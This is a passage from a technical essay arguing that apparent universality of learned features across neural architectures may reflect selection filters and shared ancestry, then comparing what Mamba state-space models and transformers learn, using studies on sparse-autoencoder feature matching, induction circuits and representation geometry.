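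Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested HybridNorm, which uses the newer placement for attention and the older one for the MLP. With 24 layers and 1.2 billion parameters, it scored slightly higher than a standard transformer on benchmarks. With 28 layers and 3 billion parameters, training broke down in all three runs, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. They attribute this to the older placement, which lets activations grow with depth. The larger network was also wider, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth, and a gentler training recipe might have prevented the failures. Still, anyone choosing a design for an expensive training run would have a good reason to avoid this one.

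### Fit to hardware

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. By 1989 researchers had both deep convolutional networks and backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, but ordinary processors were too slow at the matrix multiplications these required. This changed in the 2000s, when researchers began to use graphics chips made for video games. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

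Graphics chips help some networks much more than others. Capsule networks, designed to handle rotation and spatial arrangement better than convolutional networks do, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips. Hooker adds that a new chip costs $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers optimize for models that already have commercial uses. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly argues that chips suited to transformers could lead researchers to neglect designs that might be better in the long run.

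Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a losing idea would have won on different hardware. Recurrent networks come close to providing a test. Classic ones such as the LSTM, whose updates are nonlinear, have to process tokens in order, and *M²RNN* (2026) describes a further inefficiency. The fastest circuits on a graphics chip multiply matrices in blocks of a minimum size, and a large recurrent network usually has too few sequences in memory to fill a block, so the chip wastes much of its work on padding.

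Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, got around the sequential bottleneck with software alone. They treat all the states of a sequence of length $L$ as unknowns in one system of equations:

$$h_1 = f(0, x_1), \quad h_2 = f(h_1, x_2), \quad \dots, \quad h_L = f(h_{L-1}, x_L).$$

The method starts by guessing every state at once. It replaces $f$ with a linear approximation around the guess, solves the resulting linear system, and uses the solution as the next guess. Each linear system has the same form as a state-space model's update, so a computer can solve it in about $\log_2 L$ parallel rounds. For 1,024 tokens, that is 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. Three repetitions of this procedure were enough for the networks tested, and it ran up to 665 times faster than computing the states token by token.

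The team then trained variants of the LSTM and the GRU, a simpler gated network, each with about 7 billion parameters. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 9.16 for the LSTM variant, 9.19 for the GRU variant, 9.55 for a transformer of similar size and 8.62 for Mamba2. So competitive designs had been excluded because they were difficult to train in parallel.

The LSTM that succeeded differed somewhat from the 1997 version. To limit the computation needed for the linear systems, the team made each unit of the state depend on its own previous values but not on those of other units. They also replaced attention with the recurrent cell in a transformer's framework, and added a short convolution and gated residual layers from Mamba. Speed may not have been the original design's only handicap. According to *M²RNN*, nonlinear recurrent networks are poor at retrieving details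 from earlier in a text because they compress everything into one vector, while a transformer keeps every past token available.

### Recipes tuned for transformers

A training recipe includes choices such as the optimizer, the learning rate and the scale of the starting weights. Engineers have spent years adjusting recipes for transformers, so a new design can perform worse than a transformer simply because the recipe was tuned for transformers.

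Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 published modifications of the transformer in a single codebase, with almost all training settings fixed. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function, or changes that made the model larger or slower. Several of the other helpful modifications had been invented in the codebase the team used, which suggests that success depends partly on details of implementation. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

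They also tried to improve one design, the Universal Transformer, by tuning it. This model applies the same block to its input repeatedly. Under the standard recipe it reached a loss of 2.40, against 2.18 for the plain transformer. They tried 25 other configurations, but only two improved on 2.40, and the better of those reached 2.27.

Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should work without delicate tuning, and that if tuning were the problem, a few designs should have happened to do well with the fixed settings. Their argument is less convincing because those settings came from T5, a transformer almost identical to the baseline, and so already suited the baseline.

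Five years later, Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on 19 mostly newer changes, again with one recipe for all of them. At 1.2 billion parameters, two changes clearly improved the average score on 12 benchmarks after a correction for the number of comparisons, and five clearly lowered it. Of the two that improved it, HybridNorm failed at 3 billion parameters, while Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, still helped. Six changes that had missed the threshold for a clear improvement at 1.2 billion also helped at 3 billion, although the team trained each of these only once at the larger size. A strict filter therefore probably discards some good designs.

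The codebase can also limit which architectures are selected. Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel channels. Zhao and colleagues tested only a partial version, because their code was built for a standard residual connection and could not accommodate the full design. That version lowered scores at 1.2 billion parameters and broke down at 3 billion, although the method's inventors reported gains in a much larger model.

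The measure of success also affects which designs people keep. One variant of attention, which replaces the usual softmax with a sigmoid, had a loss only 2.4 percent above the baseline, but its benchmark score was 16 percentage points lower. A laboratory might keep this variant if it selected by loss, but would reject it if it selected by benchmarks.

The 19 candidates had already been through some selection. Zhao and colleagues considered only changes with a published evaluation on a model of at least half a billion parameters, and they left out state-space models and linear attention.

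### Copying, conversion and release

Successful components spread quickly. Narang and colleagues found that a gated activation called SwiGLU and a simplified form of normalization both helped. By 2026 both were part of Zhao and colleagues' baseline, which they describe as the standard design behind the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families.

Components also spread beyond transformers. For example, Mamba has a residual stream and Gated DeltaNet has an MLP. The short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, spread from Mamba to the LSTM and GRU variants of Danieli and colleagues.

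A component that designers have adopted may be hard to remove. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, collected 568 published experiments in which researchers removed a component from a network. Removal hurt performance in 68 percent of them and improved it in 13 percent. In Mamba-style models, all 23 removals hurt performance. These figures are rough, because a language model extracted most of the data and researchers often run such experiments to show that their own component matters. Still, they fit the idea that the parts of a finished design come to depend on each other.

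Two models are even more closely related when one is converted from the other. Engineers can replace a trained transformer's attention layers with recurrent ones, keep most of the other weights, and train the result to imitate the original. The converted model therefore inherits learned weights as well as a design. If its features match those of the original transformer, the match is very weak evidence that a recurrent network would learn the same features from scratch.

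Finally, researchers need a network's weights to study its activations. A training run that fails partway leaves no weights worth publishing, and companies keep many of their best models private. The available models are therefore ones that somebody thought others would want to use, and academics mostly study those small enough to run on their own machines.

Huh and colleagues, who argue for universality, list "sociological bias" among the limitations of their hypothesis. They write that the research community's preferences, including the goal of imitating human reasoning, have shaped which models exist. They also write that the hardware lottery may contribute to convergence, but they don't estimate how much.

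Simon and colleagues write that universal phenomena have increasingly appeared as deep learning has scaled up and "converged on best practices". Better practice may have removed the accidental effects of poor training that used to hide a real similarity, or networks may look more alike because engineers now build them more alike. Both explanations predict that agreement grows over time, so we can't use the trend to decide between them.

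### What selection can do by itself

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect of selection could be. Suppose that 20 percent of all architectures would have some property $Q$ after training. Half of the architectures with $Q$ survive the filters, but only 2 percent of the others do. Out of 1,000 architectures, 200 have $Q$ and 100 of these survive. Of the 800 without $Q$, 16 survive. The share of survivors with $Q$ is therefore

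$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.100}{0.116} \approx 0.86.$$

Selection can make a property $Q$ that most architectures lack look nearly universal without changing any network. Here, it raises the chance that two randomly chosen architectures both have $Q$ from 4 percent to 74 percent.

The odds of having $Q$ start at 1 to 4, and the filters multiply them by the ratio between the two survival rates, which is 25 here. No single filter has to favor $Q$ this strongly. Three independent filters that each favored $Q$ by a factor of three would multiply the odds by 27.

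But selection has this effect only if survival is related to $Q$. If architectures with and without $Q$ survive equally often, the share stays at 20 percent however strict the filters are. A critic who attributes an agreement between architectures to selection therefore has to explain why architectures with that property would survive more often.

There is such an explanation for at least one property. The parity task asks whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. When Danieli and colleagues trained single-layer networks on it, the transformer got 53 percent right and Mamba2 got 51 percent, both close to chance. Their LSTM and GRU variants got 100 percent right.

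Theoretical results also support this. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) cites results that place fixed-depth transformers and recurrent networks with parallelizable linear updates in computational classes that researchers believe are weaker than those general nonlinear recurrent networks can reach.

Single-layer transformers and Mamba models both fail at parity. This failure is common among sequence models largely because current chips favor designs that process all tokens in parallel, and the easiest designs to run this way share the weakness. Comparing only these two kinds of model could therefore make the failure look universal. Parity concerns what a layer can compute, not which features it learns. It is much less obvious why fit to hardware would favor features such as curve detectors or a circular arrangement of the months.

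### Related models count for less

Shared ancestry causes a different problem, which would remain even if no filter favored $Q$. If two models have most of their design in common, the second provides little new information. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. Suppose that every pair of models in a sample of $n$ has the same correlation $r$ in whether they show $Q$. The average over the sample is then only as precise as an average over

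$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent models.

Huh and colleagues' vision study has $n = 78$ models, which would count as about 2 if $r$ were 0.5 and about 9 if $r$ were 0.1. These values of $r$ are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the real one. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, since $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$, which is 2 when $r = 0.5$.

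All 78 sampled models in the earlier example had curve detectors, which put the upper limit on the share of models without them at 4 percent. That limit rises to roughly 28 percent if the effective sample is 9, and to 78 percent if it is 2.

Real models come in clusters, so a single value of $r$ is a simplification. In the extreme case where all 61 ResNets agree with each other, all 17 vision transformers agree with each other, and the two groups are independent, the sample counts as about 1.5 independent models. The correlation also depends on the claim. These models also differ in their training objectives and datasets, so they could be much better evidence that a property survives a change of objective than a change of architecture.

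Biologists distinguish traits that species inherited from a common ancestor from similar traits that evolved separately, which they call convergent evolution. The wings of bats and birds contain the same arm bones because both animals inherited them from a common ancestor, but that ancestor could not fly, so the wings themselves evolved separately. The wings are therefore evidence that flight favors a certain shape, while the shared bones mostly reflect common descent.

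Simon and colleagues compare universality in deep learning to convergent evolution, in which species that face similar problems tend to evolve similar solutions. The comparison works only if the networks reached their solutions independently. The residual streams of a transformer and a Mamba model are more like the arm bones of different mammals, which are similar because they were inherited from a common ancestor.

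Some design ideas may have arisen more than once. Spiro lists 14 traits that different research groups invented at least three times, including attention, normalization and gating, with five inventions each. If inventions count only when they come from different application areas and share no authors, each of these three still has four. But researchers read each other's papers, so two inventions with no authors in common may not be independent. Even if designers did arrive at gating several times, that would only be evidence of what designers find useful, not of what gated networks learn.

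In 1985, the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed a way to correct for shared ancestry when comparing species. He imagined 40 species that form two groups of 20 close relatives. If the species in one group have both larger bodies and larger brains, a graph of all 40 seems to show a strong association between the two traits. But the pattern could come from a single split between the groups long ago. Felsenstein's method uses the family tree to replace the 40 species with 39 independent comparisons between neighboring branches. Of these, 38 are within the groups and would show no association, so only the comparison between the two groups would support one.

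Researchers could do something similar with networks by comparing close relatives that differ in one respect, such as the transformer and Gated DeltaNet that Fu and colleagues trained. But architectures don't form a neat tree, because they can combine parts from distant lineages, much as bacteria pick up genes from distant species. The LSTM variant of Danieli and colleagues, for example, has a cell from 1997, a framework from transformers and a convolution from Mamba. A correction for shared descent would therefore have to track each component separately.

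*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, is a small test of how much lineage matters. It examines how transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers. Models of different sizes in Alibaba's Qwen family share a highly consistent circuit in which a small set of attention heads writes the relevant signal. In other families, the information appears much earlier and is spread across many components.

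A researcher who had examined only Qwen models could easily have called the circuit universal, and adding more Qwen models would have made the evidence look stronger without improving it. Architecture probably isn't the main reason the families differ, since their designs are so similar. Models in one family tend to share training data, a tokenizer and a training recipe, and companies often train small models partly on the outputs of larger ones. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

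It also lacks a useful control, which is to train the same architecture again and check whether the circuit reappears. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that researchers rarely do this. Some of the variation between families could therefore be variation between training runs. The consistency within Qwen makes this a less likely explanation for the Qwen circuit, but we can't say the same of the other circuits.

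### Four causes of agreement

Suppose researchers find $Q$ in every network they examine. $Q$ may help networks train, so researchers abandon designs without it. Or it may come with a component that designers copied, follow from being good at the task, or come from data that all the networks share.

Agreement among architectures is manufactured if it would shrink or disappear once researchers chose architectures without the usual selection filters and shared components. The filters and the shared components have to be tested with different experiments.

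| Why the networks share $Q$ | Manufactured? | What to change | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q$ helps a network train | Yes | Rescue designs that normally fail, with a different optimizer, starting scale or numerical precision | Rescued networks do the task well without $Q$ |
| $Q$ comes with a copied component | Yes | Remove the component, or add it to a network that lacks it, and retrain to equal performance | $Q$ disappears or appears with the component |
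| $Q$ follows from competence | No, if the claim covers only competent networks | Try to make a competent network without $Q$, by hand or with a training penalty on $Q$ | Every serious attempt fails |
| $Q$ comes from shared data | No | Retrain the same architectures on data without the relevant pattern | $Q$ disappears from all of them |

A good rescue must produce a network that also works on new data. Some of the networks Philipp rescued fitted only their training data, so they could not show that a network can be competent without $Q$.

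Neighboring layers may be similar simply because an architecture has residual connections. When each layer adds a small change to a residual stream, its output will resemble its input. Two architectures with residual streams may therefore both show gradual change from layer to layer, whatever they have learned. One way to test for such effects is to add residual connections to an LSTM.

Requiring competence also selects among networks, so someone making a claim about every possible architecture could call the third kind of agreement manufactured too. For a claim about competent networks, the agreement is genuine, although it can be trivial, as with the linear readout at the end of an accurate classifier. This cause of agreement is also the hardest to establish, because failing to find a competent network without $Q$ may only mean that nobody has searched well enough.

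Removing a pattern from the data can also be difficult. The months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues removed the months' co-occurrences with one another. A researcher who stopped there might have attributed the circle to the architecture and overlooked the role of other seasonal words.

Researchers can also keep the data fixed and vary the architecture. OLMo is an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE is a mixture of experts trained on the same data. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) hypothesizes that the two build their circuits differently. If so, shared data was not enough to make their circuits alike.

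Several causes can operate together. Designers copy residual connections because they help deep networks train, so a property that these connections produce belongs in both of the first two rows. Researchers can rarely separate the causes by comparing downloaded models, because the models' designs, data and training recipes all differ. They need to train networks that differ in only one component.

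### If the survivors are the population

Defenders of universality can fairly reply that selection produces a bias only when the sample differs from the population the claim is about. If the claim is about architectures that pass the filters, those are the right networks to examine, and the correct figure in the invented example is the 86 percent of them that have $Q$. The 20 percent figure describes a pool made up mostly of designs that nobody will use. An interpretability researcher who wants a tool to work on next year's language model has little reason to care about networks that fail to train or that run 600 times too slowly.

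This reply works well against the charge of selection bias if the claim is limited in this way, but it doesn't address shared ancestry. The survivors could be the right population and still contain only a few independent designs, in which case a sample of 78 gives a much less precise estimate than it seems to. The models people use also differ from the models whose weights researchers can download.

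The limited claim also holds only while the filters stay the same. If a new training method raised the survival rate of architectures without $Q$ from 2 percent to 20 percent, 160 of them would survive in the earlier example, alongside the 100 with $Q$. The share of survivors with $Q$ would fall from 86 to 38 percent. Danieli and colleagues show that software alone can weaken a filter that kept classic recurrent networks out of large-scale language modeling for years.

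Limiting the claim to survivors also makes the agreement harder to explain. Huh and colleagues argue that networks converge because they all model the same reality. If they are right, convergence should extend to competent networks that failed a filter for an unrelated reason, such as slow training on graphics chips. A study of survivors can't test this prediction, so it can't rule out that the filters produced the agreement.

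## Do state-space models learn what transformers learn?

Like transformers, state-space models train well, run fast on graphics chips and have public weights, so comparing the two can't show what networks without these traits learn. But state-space models don't use attention, so researchers can use them to check whether the features and circuits found in transformers depend on attention. Most of the comparisons involve Mamba, often its smallest version, which has 130 million parameters.

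### How a Mamba block moves information

In a transformer, each token can draw directly on every earlier one. An attention head computes a query $q_t$ for the current token and compares it with a key $k_s$ for each token so far. It turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the tokens' values $v_s$:

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, v_s, \qquad \alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})},$$

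where $d$ is the length of the query. The model stores all the keys and values, so token 500 can use token 3 as easily as token 499.

A Mamba block stores no keys or values. In the equations that Wang and colleagues give, it handles each token in four steps:

1. It multiplies the token's residual-stream vector by one matrix to get an input and by another to get a gate.
2. A short convolution mixes this input with the inputs of the three tokens before it.
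3. The block shrinks its old state and adds new material. The output of the convolution determines both how much of the old state survives and what the block adds, so the state can pass almost unchanged through an unimportant token.
4. The block reads from the new state, multiplies the result by the gate and adds it to the residual stream.

Anything Mamba retains from a distant token must persist through every state update in between. In Mamba-130M, each layer's state has 24,576 numbers, however long the text is. Wang and colleagues compared it with Pythia-160M, a transformer that stores 1,536 numbers per token in each layer, so from the 17th token on, each Pythia layer stores more than a Mamba layer's state. Mamba also has no separate MLP, because each block does the work of both attention and an MLP. Mamba-130M has 24 layers, while Pythia-160M has 12.

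The two models are otherwise similar. Both have a residual stream of 768 numbers, use the same tokenizer and learned to predict the next token on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. This makes the comparison of architectures cleaner, because differences in data can't explain a mismatch. However, a match could be due to the data or the residual stream they have in common.

### A state-space model as a form of attention

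Mamba's update looks nothing like attention, but the two are mathematically close. Tri Dao and Albert Gu, who designed Mamba, showed this in *Transformers are SSMs* (2024) and called the result structured state space duality. Take one channel of a simplified block. The input $x_t$ is a single number, the state $h_t$ is a short vector, and a number $a_t$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the state survives:

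$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t \cdot h_t.$$

The block computes the vectors $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current token. Substituting the first equation into itself for every earlier step gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} (C_t \cdot B_s)\,(a_{s+1} a_{s+2} \cdots a_t)\, x_s.$$

This is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, as in attention. $C_t$ acts as the query, $B_s$ as the key and $x_s$ as the value, and the product of the $a$'s shrinks the weights on older tokens. For example, if $a_2 = 0.9$, $a_3 = 0.5$ and every $C_t \cdot B_s$ is 1, then $y_3 = 0.45x_1 + 0.5x_2 + x_3$. Updating the state token by token gives the same answer as building the whole table of weights at once.

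Mamba-2 has exactly this form. In the original Mamba, each coordinate of the state decays at its own rate, so the weight between two tokens is a sum of several such terms. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write this weight as a sum in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* to apply attention-based tools to Mamba.

Unlike ordinary attention weights, the weights in a state-space model can be negative and needn't add up to 1. The state is also too small to keep an unlimited number of tokens distinct.

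The duality between state-space models and attention makes Mamba a less independent test of universality. If Mamba and transformers both compute weighted sums from something like queries and keys, an attention-like circuit in Mamba is less surprising than one in an unrelated design would be. The test still has some value, because networks that can compute similar functions may learn different ones.

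### Matching features one by one

Wang and colleagues published the first feature-by-feature comparison in October 2024. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after each layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, then recorded each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature.

The average best correlation between Mamba and Pythia was 0.74. Two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model averaged 0.81, so the autoencoders alone accounted for 0.19 of the 0.26 by which Mamba's score fell short of 1. Pythia and a copy trained from a different random seed averaged 0.76. Changing the seed therefore lowered the score by 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowered it by only another 0.02.

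More than 60 percent of Pythia's features matched a Mamba feature about as well as they matched one in another Pythia trained from a different seed. This is quite strong evidence, and the comparison between seeds makes it better than most studies of universality. Individual neurons, by contrast, showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba. A repeat with RWKV, another modern recurrent design, gave similar results with slightly lower scores. The team suspected that the training of the autoencoders contributed to the lower scores.

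The 0.02 gap might slightly underestimate the difference, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and so twice as many candidates that could match well by luck. Searching from Mamba to Pythia gave higher scores despite the smaller pool, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple features.

Most of the best matches are simple features. Pairs with a correlation near 1 typically fire on a single token, such as a particular punctuation mark or word ending. More than 30 percent of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95. Features that GPT-4o rated as more complex tended to match less well, mostly between 0.3 and 0.8. Features below 0.2 usually had no identifiable pattern.

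Both models have a feature for a comma, which is unsurprising because they share a tokenizer and the comma's embedding enters the residual stream before the first layer. A feature for "return statements in code" would be much better evidence of universality, because a model has to combine several tokens to recognize a return statement. The average of 0.74 includes both kinds of feature, so it doesn't show how well the complex ones match. Complex features have lower scores, but they also match less well between two Pythia models, so the lower scores don't point to a difference between architectures.

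The features also appeared in the same order in both models. A feature in layer $l$ of Pythia usually had its best match around layer $2l$ of Mamba, which is the same relative depth. The main exception was near the input, where Mamba uses somewhat more of its layers for simple features.

### Induction, one token late

Two models can have similar features but compute them differently, so Wang and colleagues also looked for an induction circuit, which completes repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and "Harry" appears again, the model predicts "Potter".

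When "Harry Potter" has appeared earlier in a text, transformers usually use two attention heads in different layers to predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". The first head copies information about "Harry" to the position of "Potter". When "Harry" appears again, the second head attends to the position after the earlier "Harry" and copies "Potter" from it.

To find the corresponding circuit in Mamba, the team replaced internal values with values from a corrupted text, one location at a time, and measured how much the score for the right answer fell. Corrupting the state in layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points. Layer 20 had a much smaller effect, and most other layers had almost none. The crucial information entered the layer-17 state one token after "Potter", by which point the short convolution had combined "Harry" and "Potter" and passed the pair to the state. The team calls this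 delay the off-by-one motif and says they don't know why it forms. They also saw it in an early look at a second task, where the model must work out which of two people received something.

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) found the same delay in small models trained from scratch. Each prompt lists pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9" and ends with a letter, and the model has to give that letter's number. The researchers corrupted the relevant letter in the list, then restored the original activations at one position to see whether the right answer came back.

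In transformers, restoring the second layer's input at the number's position brought the answer back completely. In Mamba this had almost no effect, because the first layer had already done the whole lookup. That layer's convolution had carried information about the letter past its number to the next letter. This happened in nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task to any useful degree.

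Arora and colleagues then removed the convolution and retrained Mamba, which could no longer learn the task. But it could still learn a harder version, where the two items in a pair need not be next to each other. It used two layers and stored the association in the same place as a transformer does. With the convolution, Mamba had again relied on a single layer for this harder version.

The convolution explains at least part of the difference between the circuits. It hides a similarity, because at a general level both designs associate two items and later look one of them up. A tool that relies on finding the association at the second item would work on the transformer and fail on the usual Mamba.

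Mamba is also not typical of state-space models. At the largest size tested, it gave the right answer a probability of 90 percent on the simpler task. Two earlier designs, Hyena and H3, reached 30 percent and 1 percent. So results for Mamba are weak evidence about state-space models in general, even though Mamba is the one still in use.

### Different overall shape, similar neighborhoods

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, September 2026) compared larger models, pairing Pythia with Mamba at 1.4 billion parameters and Falcon with FalconMamba at 7 billion. It examined the geometry of the residual stream at two scales, using about 500,000 token vectors for the larger scale.

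The large-scale shape of the token vectors differs clearly between transformers and Mamba. In transformers, one direction accounts for a disproportionate share of the variation between tokens, so the cloud of vectors is long and thin. This is true of Llama 3 and Qwen2 as well as Pythia. In Mamba, the variation is spread over many more directions.

Jamba2, a hybrid with both attention and Mamba layers, gives the best evidence about the cause. After each attention layer, the leading direction accounts for more of the variation, and the number of directions in effective use falls. The Mamba layers that follow gradually reverse both changes. Differences in data, tokenizer or training recipe can't explain this pattern, because it occurs within one network. A simple effect of depth can't explain it either, because the changes reverse repeatedly.

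*Lost in State Space* (2026), a smaller study, seems to contradict this. It reports that vectors for unrelated sentences in Mamba-130M point in almost exactly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Both results could be right. If every vector contains the same large offset, cosines will be close to 1 even when the remaining variation is evenly spread, and measures of variance usually subtract that offset first. The studies also used models of different sizes, and one looked at sentences while the other looked at tokens. Still, Mamba uses its space evenly only by some measures.

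The different shapes seem to have little effect on what the models store. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz passed each layer's vectors through a narrow autoencoder and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The changes were similar in Mamba and the transformer at every width, except in Mamba's last layer, which was far more sensitive. They also trained probes to read facts such as a person's occupation or a country's capital. Probes limited to the same number of dimensions did about equally well on both models, and removing the leading directions reduced their performance by similar amounts. The transformer's dominant direction therefore doesn't seem to hold a disproportionate share of the facts.

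Pythia and Mamba agree much better at the small scale. For 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, each token's ten nearest neighbors overlapped strongly between the two models at the same relative depth. CKA, which considers all the distances together, averaged 0.52 between the best-matching layers on ordinary text and 0.78 on sentences that expressed the same kind of fact. These scores came from the raw vectors, but the gap also appeared after the researchers rescaled both spaces to remove the difference in shape.

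The choice of tokens may partly explain the higher figure. The researchers took each vector at the last token of the fact's object, such as "Europe" in a sentence about a continent. There are only a few continents, so many sentences end in the same word, and both models probably place those sentences close together. Some of the agreement would then come from the repeated words rather than a shared understanding of geography.

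The timing fits this explanation. Pythia's neighborhoods matched Mamba's after 5,000 training steps, about 4 percent of the total, while the overall shape took about 25 percent of training to settle. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn simple word-pair statistics first, and these depend on the text rather than the architecture. The periodic number representations that Fu and colleagues found in Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet could have the same origin.

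### Two studies with opposite headlines

Two other studies from 2026 reach very different conclusions about whether Mamba-130M learns the same features as transformers. Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder report in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* that 99.98 percent of Mamba-130M's features align with features of Pythia-70M. Mohan and colleagues report that only 5 percent of features transfer between Mamba-130M and GPT-2 Small.

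| | Nagaraj and colleagues | Mohan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small |
| Same tokenizer and training data as Mamba? | Yes, apart from the removal of duplicate texts | No |
| Autoencoder | Expands activations into 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia | Compresses 768 numbers to 230 |
| Measure | Overlap of the tokens on which two features fire | "Transferable" features, with no definition beside the figure |
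| Headline | 99.98 percent aligned | 5 percent transferable |

Nagaraj and colleagues compared one middle layer of Mamba with one middle layer of Pythia on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each Mamba feature, they found the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. These highest similarities ranged from 0.23 to 0.41. The team called a Mamba feature aligned if its highest similarity was above 0.35, and all but three of the 12,288 features were.

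They chose this cutoff after seeing the scores, and a cutoff of 0.42 would have given 0 percent. If two features fire equally often, a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 means they share only about half of their tokens, which is a generous standard for "near-identical". They also acknowledge that they had no chance baseline.

Their scores are also surprisingly low compared with those of Wang and colleagues, who found many near-perfect matches for single-token features. This may be because Nagaraj and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak. Whatever the cause, the 99.98 percent figure mostly reflects the cutoff they chose.

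They also hypothesize that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated formatting patterns in one feature. In their example, a Mamba feature fires on hyphens, capital letters and slashes in web addresses, while its Pythia counterpart fires only on line breaks after times in tables. But this is only one pair of features, and Mamba's autoencoder had far fewer features than Pythia's, which could produce the same mixing.

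The 5 percent figure is even harder to use. It appears in one sentence of an appendix to a paper mainly about improving Mamba's performance by amplifying some of its activations. The autoencoder compresses activations instead of separating them into thousands of features, so its outputs can't be compared with those of the other studies. GPT-2 and Mamba also differ in tokenizer and training data, so a low score might not be due to architecture.

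Another result from Mohan and colleagues has a similar weakness. They disabled the parts of each model that they associated with particular facts, then measured perplexity on prompts about those facts. For capitals, Mamba's perplexity rose from 40 to 231, while GPT-2's fell from 121 to 79. They conclude that Mamba stores knowledge in fewer places. But GPT-2 improved without the parts that supposedly held its knowledge, so the method may have picked the wrong parts.

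The two headline figures measure different things in different transformers, so they don't contradict each other. Neither is a good reason to revise the estimate from Wang and colleagues, whose comparisons across seeds and autoencoders showed what score to expect from similar models.

### A structure that transformers don't form

The clearest difference in representations comes from a synthetic task. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, state-space models and hybrids, each with 150 to 160 million parameters, to report where a token had appeared in a random sequence of 200 tokens. The vocabulary included a separate answer token for each of the 200 positions.

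In Mamba-2, the embeddings of these position tokens formed a spiral, with neighboring positions next to each other. Hybrids lost some of the spiral during training but kept neighboring positions close together. Transformers solved the task without arranging the positions in any visible order, both with rotary position encoding (a standard way to tell a transformer where each token is) and without any position encoding.

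The months of the year form a circle because text contains their order, but random sequences contain no word statistics that could explain the spiral. Pantazopoulos and colleagues attribute the spiral to the way a state-space model updates its state one step at a time. It appears in every model with state-space blocks and in no pure transformer, which supports their explanation.

The state-space models alone would be poor evidence, because none reached 95 percent accuracy within 20 million training examples. Their spiral could reflect a half-learned solution, since they first learned positions near the beginning and end of the sequence and only later improved in the middle. But the hybrids kept the positions in order and reached 95 percent after about 12 million examples, compared with about 7 million for the standard transformer. So networks can do this task well with or without the ordered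 structure, and a claim that all competent networks form it would be false.

In another synthetic task, from *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), models had to infer which of five hidden states a process was in from the data it generated. Mamba's final layer formed five clusters, one for each state, as transformers' layers did. This task strongly favors separating the five states, whereas finding a token's position doesn't require neighboring positions to have similar embeddings.

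### Does the residual stream favor agreement?

Whether Mamba and transformers look alike depends on the property, and the reasons differ too.

| Property | Do the designs agree? | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Features for single tokens | Yes, very closely | Shared tokenizer and text |
| More complex features | Partly, but two transformers also agree only partly | Unclear |
| Nearest neighbors of a token | Largely | Shared text and vocabulary, at least in part |
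| Induction | Same general method, different position and number of layers | Mamba's short convolution |
| Overall spread of the vectors | No | Attention layers |
| Ordered embeddings for positions | No | Step-by-step updates of the state |

State-space models and transformers are most alike in properties that researchers measured in the residual stream, which is what each layer passes to the next. Even *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025), which covers 21 pretrained models, takes its measurements there. This is a sensible choice because both designs have a residual stream.

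But the choice probably raises the agreement. The stream begins with the embedding of the current token and ends with a vector from which the model predicts the next one. With the same tokenizer and training text, both models start with the same information and are trained to make nearly the same predictions. The middle layers can differ more, but each only adds to what is already in the stream. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also cite Yoo (2026), who found that most of what a layer adds comes from processing each token separately, and that this part is very similar in the two designs.

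The designs differ in how tokens exchange information, and much of that exchange happens outside the stream. A transformer holds earlier tokens in its keys and values, and Mamba holds them in its state. *Lost in State Space* used probes to classify sentences from Mamba's final state, and the probes always predicted the most common class. Mamba itself reads from the state successfully, so this result doesn't show that the state is empty, but it does show that a method that works on the stream can fail completely on the state.

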